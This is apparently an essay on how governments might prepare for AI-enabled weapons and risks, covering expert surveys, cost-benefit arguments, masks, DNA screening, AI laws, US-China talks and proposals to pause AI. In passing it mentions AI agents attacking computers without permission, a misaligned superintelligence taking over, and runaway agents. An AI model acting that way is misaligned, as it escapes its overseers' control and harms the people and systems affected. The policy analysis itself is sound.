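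Newer estimates for AI sound more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was above 10 per cent even if both took practical precautions.

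But a "catastrophe" in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost. The estimated chances of catastrophe from environmental harm and unemployment also passed 10 per cent with precautions in place, so these numbers aren't the odds of mass death. The distinction matters for spending because a 0.1 per cent chance of a billion deaths means a million expected deaths, ten times as many as a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths.

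Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives forecasts for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume such AI arrives before 2100.

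The AI Futures group, best known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027, forecasts a narrower milestone called the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier. An automated coder might be enough to produce a new cyberweapon, but a weapon that needs laboratories or factories could take much longer.

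Experts have sometimes underestimated the speed of AI progress. Shulman and Thornley mention forecasts from August 2021 of AI's scores on four tests. Less than a year later, the best systems' scores on two of the tests were outside the range that the forecasters had thought 90 per cent likely. This is a small sample, but it is a reason not to plan around the median date alone.

### When is it better to wait?

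Waiting lets a government learn more before it spends. Suppose a defence costs $10 billion and takes five years to build, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the weapon it protects against is possible. Suppose also that everyone will know in five years whether the weapon is possible. Waiting saves the government $8 billion on average, because there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't need to build the defence. But if the weapon is possible, the defence will be ready in ten years instead of five.

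If the weapon is possible and someone is equally likely to use it in any of the next 20 years, there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack during those extra five years (0.2 × 0.25). Waiting is better only if the defence would prevent less than $160 billion of harm in such an attack, since 5 per cent of that is $8 billion. At $10 million a life, $160 billion is equivalent to 16,000 deaths.

Now suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the early forecasts are right, and that otherwise the attack is many decades away. The chance of an attack during the delay falls to 0.5 per cent, and the break-even point rises to 160,000 lives. If the weapon could kill millions and the defence works, it would still be better to build the defence now, even for a government that thinks the early forecasts are probably wrong.

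How long a defence takes to build matters as much as when an attack might come. With a year's warning, for example, a government could safely put off a defence that takes six months to build, but not one that takes five years.

Waiting can also make spending more effective, because early preparations may suit the wrong weapon. The 1946 plan for international control of uranium would have needed rebuilding within about ten years. That risk favours measures that would help against many possible weapons, or that are cheap enough to abandon.

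In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticises Jones for leaving out this kind of learning. In Jones's model, people choose their spending once and never revise it. Lashkari points to work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which people learn about a technology's dangers while deciding how fast to adopt it. If the harm is irreversible, slower adoption can be best, so uncertainty can be a reason to delay the dangerous technology rather than the defence against it.

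### Are the probabilities just invented?

These estimates are largely guesses. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect surveys of AI risk, including overconfidence and sensitivity to question wording. He also quotes critics who think that people already worried about extinction designed the best-known survey. Multiplying one guess by another can make the result look much more precise than it is.

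Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, as long as the true risks are above some low value. This reply works well for the size of the danger but less well for the effect of the spending, which could be close to zero. Lashkari raises the possibility of preparing as if the worst probability in a plausible range were the true one. That would favour more spending if only the danger were uncertain, but the effect of the spending is uncertain too, and in the worst case it does nothing.

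Some preparation is worth its cost even without speculative assumptions. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this would remove about a fifth of the existing risk. Shulman and Thornley think the pandemic measures they propose would cost less than that $32 billion a year and achieve more. Any protection against engineered diseases would be an additional benefit.

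### Would tiny chances justify any cost?

If future lives count as much as present ones, almost any expense can seem worthwhile. Suppose that extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives. Spending $10 billion to make it less likely by one in a billion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, at $1 million each. Nobody could tell whether the money had changed the odds that much, so anyone could use the same argument to demand money for any frightening scenario.

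Shulman and Thornley accept that this reasoning goes too far for a democratic government, which would have to cut pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk. They propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, based on what people alive now would pay. The same $10 billion would then save about eight people in expectation, at $1.2 billion each, so the programme would clearly fail the test. This approach counts future people only as much as present people care about them, which many philosophers would reject. But Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme passes even this test, so governments can agree to a great deal of preparation without settling that dispute.

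### Delayed cures and present needs

Preparation could also lead to deaths if it slowed AI down. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If an extra dollar loses value slowly as people get richer, the answer is as high as 33 per cent. On more cautious assumptions, it is 2 per cent or less. But even cautious people might accept 25 per cent if AI also halved death rates, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI.

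About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay would mean around 30 million more deaths, or 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worth it. That is a demanding threshold, though it would be somewhat lower if we counted years of life, since most of those who die are old. Preparations that don't slow AI avoid these extra deaths. Lashkari warns that it is hard to separate such preparations from those that do slow AI, because most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how companies develop it.

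Money spent preparing for future weapons could instead help people now. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, a twentieth of the cost in this section's first example. To match them, the $10 billion in that example would have to cut the chance of a billion deaths by one in 500, which very few preparations could plausibly do. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed sum therefore has a strong case for funding malaria programmes first.

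The comparison matters less for governments, which rarely choose between the two. The United States already spends millions of dollars for each life saved through road safety and pollution control, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that an average American is about ten times as likely to die in a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade as in a car accident. If that is even roughly right, governments should look first for the money in programmes that spend much more per life saved than preparation would.

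## What should be prepared now, and what can wait?

A government willing to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on preparation still has to decide what to fund first. Some work would be a waste of money now, because superintelligent AI could later do it faster and better than people. Other work has to start early, either because AI can't speed it up much or because the danger could arrive before AI can help.

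### The case for leaving it to superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument against nearly all early preparation. According to this argument, many of the new dangers will arise only after someone builds superintelligence. If that superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems, so only alignment is worth working on today.

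This is right about a lot of research. A year of laboratory work done today saves about five weeks later if AI makes research ten times faster, and less than four days if AI makes it a hundred times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which would make a difference only until AI got good at finding them.

Starting early saves much more time on things AI can't speed up. If a factory takes three years to build no matter how clever its designers are, starting today saves three years. Treaties, trained staff and new institutions also take a long time to put in place, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would shorten that time dramatically.

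Waiting for AI to run the defence also fails if the danger comes first. AI might help someone design a new disease well before it could defend against one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect highly destructive technologies to be among the early challenges.

Some preparations cannot wait because the opportunity to make them will pass. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future wealth and power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so both might sign while neither knows who will win. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it would have little reason to sign.

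Another weakness in the case for deferral is that "aligned" leaves open whom the AI serves. A superintelligence that obeys one government will design weapons if that government asks for them, and other countries may have nothing comparable to protect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want as many people as possible to have access to superintelligent advice, though not to dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. Nobody has shown how to reliably provide the advice while withholding the dangerous knowledge.

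### Which dangers can wait?

Applied to the weapons considered so far, these conditions give quite different answers.

| Danger | Why waiting could fail | Worth doing now | Can mostly wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapons | AI agents have already attacked computers without permission | Replacing old software in power and water systems, and keeping manual controls | Hunting for individual flaws by hand |
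| Engineered diseases | Attackers may get useful help before buildings and stockpiles are ready | Masks, cleaner air, early detection and checks on DNA orders | Vaccines against particular imagined germs |
| Mirror bacteria | Agreement is easier while nobody is close to making them | Deciding where research should stop | Detailed plans for treatment |
| Drone swarms | Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now | Agreeing on limits, and protecting likely targets | Huge stocks of today's interceptors |
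| Much larger nuclear arsenals | Treaties take years to negotiate | Talks on new limits | Rules for arsenals a thousand times today's size |
| Loss of a second strike | New submarines take well over a decade to build | Backup communications and more varied ways to retaliate | Choosing a successor to every existing weapon |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | It may arrive earlier than expected | A few experts who follow the field | Nearly everything else |
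| Weapons based on undiscovered physics | Nobody knows what to prepare for | Attention to surprising results | Nearly everything else |

The nuclear entries are more urgent than they look. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade, so they suggest developing many different ways to retaliate instead of trying to protect the existing ones from every possible breakthrough. They admit that this could start an arms race.

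Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms formed during this period could affect how many drones countries build later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put nanotechnology among the things that can mostly wait, since it will probably come late in a technology explosion. That advice depends on forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. In a regular competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. On that trend, scientists would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached in 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse still recommend that at least a few people become experts in nanotechnology, a precaution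 that takes little effort, in case the expected order is wrong.

### Getting the protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. This approach, called differential technology development, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection comes first. It doesn't require stopping technology altogether or believing that a dangerous invention will never arrive.

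*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the dangerous thing itself less dangerous, like a lock that stops a bomb from going off without authorisation. A defensive technology limits the resulting harm, as a mask does in an epidemic. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as when mirror molecules for medicines are made chemically.

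The order matters more when research speeds up. Suppose a weapon needs 30 years of research at today's pace, and its defence needs 35 years of research followed by five years of building. The world is unprotected for ten years. If research goes ten times faster but building doesn't, the weapon arrives after three years and the defence after eight and a half. The gap shrinks to five and a half years, but as much new technology arrives in that time as would arrive in 55 years at today's pace. If the research on the defence is already done and building starts today, the gap is only two years.

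Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants faster progress in technologies that protect people from disease, cyberattacks, physical attack and misinformation, preferably ones that communities can use without relying on a central authority. He argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to keep their freedom, whereas people in places that are easy to attack have to accept a powerful protector. If good enough defences exist, d/acc is an alternative to Bostrom's surveillance.

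It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Research on how viruses escape immunity helps people who make vaccines, but it might also help someone who wants to defeat them. Missile defence equipment is purely defensive, but it could provoke a first strike. Masks and clean air are appealing in large part because they have neither problem. Slowing dangerous technologies is even harder than identifying protective ones, because it requires cooperation from whoever wants the dangerous ones most.

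### Masks, lamps and sewage

The best-developed defences are against disease, and the simplest is a reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters, which works against any airborne germ, natural or designed. The American workplace safety regulator assumes that a well-fitted half-face model lets in no more than a tenth of airborne particles.

If such masks stop 90 per cent of transmission, and someone wears one at a share c of the encounters that could spread the disease, the reproduction number falls from R to

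R × (1 − 0.9c)

To bring R, the number of people each case infects, from 3 to below one, people would have to wear masks at about 74 per cent of their encounters with others. For an R of 10, they would have to wear them at every encounter. Families eat and sleep together, so masks alone probably wouldn't stop a very contagious disease. They could still keep enough nurses, drivers and power station workers healthy to run essential services, which would prevent many of the worst consequences.

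Stockpiling respirators is cheap. At around $30 each, respirators for all of the roughly 55 million essential workers in the United States would cost about $1.7 billion, plus the cost of spare filters. In early 2020, the national stockpile held around 12 million disposable N95 masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require up to 3.5 billion. Masks have to be stockpiled before an outbreak because demand surges worldwide once one begins.

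Germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air without anyone having to wear protective equipment. Hospitals have used one kind for decades, but it burns skin and eyes, so they have to keep it away from people. Far-ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, also damages germs, but the outer layer of dead skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb most of it, so far-ultraviolet lamps could shine into occupied rooms.

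Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen*, 2022). They sprayed bacteria into the air continuously and switched on five ceiling lamps. Live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour to the room's existing three. The dose was within the American guideline for eight hours of skin exposure.

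Results from a chamber may not hold in a school, though. The lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in indoor air. Hairless mice showed no extra skin cancers after 66 weeks of exposure, but nobody has decades of data on people. It is also unclear how many infections cleaner air would prevent. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of ordinary germicidal ultraviolet in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The main comparison showed no significant reduction in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer. Residents could still infect one another in their bedrooms, which had no lamps.

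Far-ultraviolet lamps still cost hundreds of dollars or more, and equipping most public buildings would take years, so they are a good example of a preparation worth starting before anyone knows which disease is coming. Large trials in schools and offices would cost very little compared with full installation, and would show whether it is worth the money.

Early detection gives every other response more time to work. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or aircraft waste water and look for any sequence that is growing exponentially or shows signs of engineering, even if they don't know in advance which pathogen to look for. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has the disease instead of one in 100 gains about 33 days. The American government's budget for 2026 proposed cutting sewage monitoring from roughly $125 million a year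 to $25 million, which seems unwise.

Vaccines will be too slow at first even if everything goes well. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days. In the earlier example, where an attack infects 100 people with a disease whose R is 2, about 105 million people catch it in the round of infections ending on day 100. Masks, clean air and early warning would have to hold the outbreak back until the vaccine came.

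### Checking orders for DNA

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The companies can compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because these checks restrict access to materials, they work whether an attacker's instructions came from a textbook or from AI. They don't stop someone who can obtain a germ or make DNA without placing an order.

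AI can weaken such checks by redesigning a protein until it no longer resembles the one on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, tested this on computers without making any of the proteins. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. This is encouraging because the repair took only months and needed no new laws, but a 3 per cent gap may still matter if an attacker can try repeatedly.

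Free screening software exists, so cost is a poor reason not to screen. The bigger weakness is that screening is voluntary for many companies, so a buyer can look for one that doesn't do it. In May 2025, an executive order told American officials to replace the existing screening rules for federally funded research within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Compulsory screening in the main producing countries is probably the easiest measure here to justify, since it costs little and hardly affects honest researchers.

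### Can AI companies hold back dangerous abilities?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy built around capability thresholds. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. It promises to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that crosses a threshold, and sometimes before it finishes developing the model. Thresholds are meant to let people agree on how to respond to a dangerous model without agreeing on when one will arrive.

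The promises have proved easy to change. Besides redefining its second threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a pause by the more careful company may let a less careful one go ahead, but it means the commitment fails under the competitive pressure it was supposed to withstand.

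Limits on access have held up better. A company can give its most capable system to a few vetted users and a restricted version to everyone else, as OpenAI has done with the cyberattack abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Defenders can then repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The restrictions also hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose ordinary questions set off a filter.

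Restricting a model gains time only until someone releases a similar one without safeguards. If that takes a year, governments have a year to distribute masks and fix software, which is far too little time to refit buildings or replace submarines.

Generous and colleagues want governments to go further and use AI to look for new threats. A thousand AI attempts at a new code-breaking method might cost a few hundred dollars, whereas a team of human experts could spend a million dollars on one promising idea. They argue that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents would discover on a supercomputer, so the only way to know is to try. That argument may hold for finding flaws in a country's own submarines, but searching for disease threats is a much worse idea, because a successful search would create dangerous knowledge that a leak could spread.

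### Rehearsing the crisis

Officials can practise decisions they may one day have to make in hours. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play senior American officials who have to advise the president in a crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. First, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it equates with AGI, and asks the government for support.

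The participants soon found that they couldn't judge whether the technical claims were true. Much of what they recommended depended on that judgement and on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster, more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

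The exercises are weak evidence of what would really happen, because the participants' starting beliefs shaped much of what they chose. But they point to a cheap and useful step governments can take now, which is to hire and train people who can quickly test an AI company's claims. It would be too late to start hiring and training them in the middle of a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. If someone could measure this, officials wouldn't have to argue about whether the emergency had begun.

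An exercise helps only if somebody acts on the results. In 2019, the US government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a pandemic in which a new influenza virus killed 586,000 Americans. It exposed shortages of protective equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Since August 2025, companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their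 worldwide turnover. The EU later delayed other parts of the Act but kept the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so any weapon remotely like a nuclear one would qualify. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on training.

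New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but doesn't take effect until January 2027. Many other state AI laws have nothing to do with weapons. An Illinois act that took effect in January 2026, for instance, bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

These laws mainly regulate companies. The EU Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European government could use AI to design a new weapon without breaking the Act. The laws therefore address the risk of small groups misusing a commercial model far better than they address the risk from states.

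In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police", and it is not legally enforceable. Outside auditors could still be useful if they publish what they find, since the companies' own tests have been hard for anyone else to check.

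### Talks between Washington and Beijing

No national law can stop another country from building a weapon. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

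US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

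Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is much vaguer, because "taking part" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine-generated list.

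Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi Jinping both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). On the same trip, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said China would rather make the UN the main forum for AI rules but is willing to keep talking to the United States directly (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

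The two governments set the November exchange for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, described it as upcoming. He argued that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

An incident channel needs far less trust than the Baruch Plan's inspections would have, and both sides gain if it keeps either from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Its value depends on whether someone answers at the other end and whether the two sides have agreed on what counts as an incident. Running the talks alongside trade negotiations means a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt them.

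### Should AI development slow down?

Some people want to gain time by slowing AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. The other steps depend on competitors and governments agreeing.

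Others want to ban or pause advanced AI development. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The statistician Will Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supports a temporary global pause because he thinks society is unprepared for AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

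Opponents reply that a pause would delay cures for diseases and other benefits, and that China might get ahead. The objection about China applies much more to a pause by the United States alone than to an agreement that binds both countries. Each side would have to check the other's data centres, which is difficult but easier than looking for a hidden laboratory.

A pause would help most if people used it to prepare masks, buildings and treaties, and would help least with defences that only AI could invent. In the earlier example, the weapon arrived after three years, and a defence that had already been invented took five years to build. If AI's speed-up started two years later, ordinary research during the pause would cover two of the 30 years of work the weapon needs, and the weapon would arrive after 4.8 years. The gap between weapon and defence would shrink from two years to about ten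 weeks. But if the defence still needed 35 years of research before anyone could build it, the pause would delay the defence as much as the weapon, and the gap would stay at five and a half years.

A pause in training could also make later progress more abrupt. If computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year during a two-year pause, companies would resume training with about six times as much as they had before. A pause on building data centres, which Sanders also supports, would reduce this problem.

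MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing the fastest part of the intelligence explosion, and suggest three ways to do it. One is for the leading country to build a large lead, then use it to slow down at the critical moment. It would have to promise rivals a share of the benefits, but they might not believe it, or might try to sabotage its project before the lead became decisive. Another is for governments to require safety tests before release. This would probably need international agreement to avoid rewarding countries without such rules.

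The last suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion *sooner*. Making algorithms more efficient now would leave less room for sudden improvement later and spread change over a longer period. This is ingenious but risky, because it gives up preparation time, which is certainly valuable, for a gentler acceleration that may not happen. Acting on it would require strong evidence about how much room for improvement remains, and nobody has that evidence yet.

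In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests, as a last resort, AI chips that would stop working unless several international bodies authorised them every week. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if they saw a disaster coming. The authorisation would apply to every chip or to none, so no country could use it just to weaken its rivals. But companies would have to build the mechanism into chips years before a crisis.

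### Protecting society instead of restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict who can build or use capable AI, which they call "nonproliferation". They argue that such restrictions won't last, because any given model keeps getting cheaper to match and an effective ban would need every country to enforce it. They also say the restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or theft could affect everybody. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents wherever they come from.

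They also think that AI models are often the wrong place to put safeguards. A model asked to write a polite email to a colleague can't tell whether the email is part of a fraud, because the harmful part is elsewhere. Email filters and banks can see more of the context. For biological attacks, they likewise favor defenses outside the model, such as screening DNA orders. And if defenders can use the best AI to find flaws in their own software, restricting that AI may hurt them more than it hurts attackers.

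This argument is convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair their systems and most requests look innocent, but less so for biology. Some biology requests are recognisable as steps towards a weapon, so refusing them does little harm. Fixes to buildings may also take years, compared with minutes for software. Restrictions will be temporary because AI is getting cheaper, but they are still useful when a stockpile is two years from completion. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument barely applies to governments that build weapons deliberately.

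Resilience has its own political problem, which is that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise, as Generous and colleagues observe. The nearly empty mask stockpile of 2020 supports their point. Restrictions on AI may be easier to pass because they cost taxpayers little. The cheapest forms of resilience avoid much of this problem because they are useful even if the threat never arrives. Better ventilation reduces ordinary flu, and manual controls keep the power on after a storm.

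Resilience can't protect against some dangers. Nobody knows how to protect forests, crops and people from mirror bacteria, which might have no natural enemies, or how to survive a large nuclear war without losing millions of lives. The only good defence against these weapons is to prevent people from making or using them. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about restricting AI don't justify lifting restrictions on mirror cells or plutonium, which are much easier to restrict because far fewer people want them than want a better AI model.
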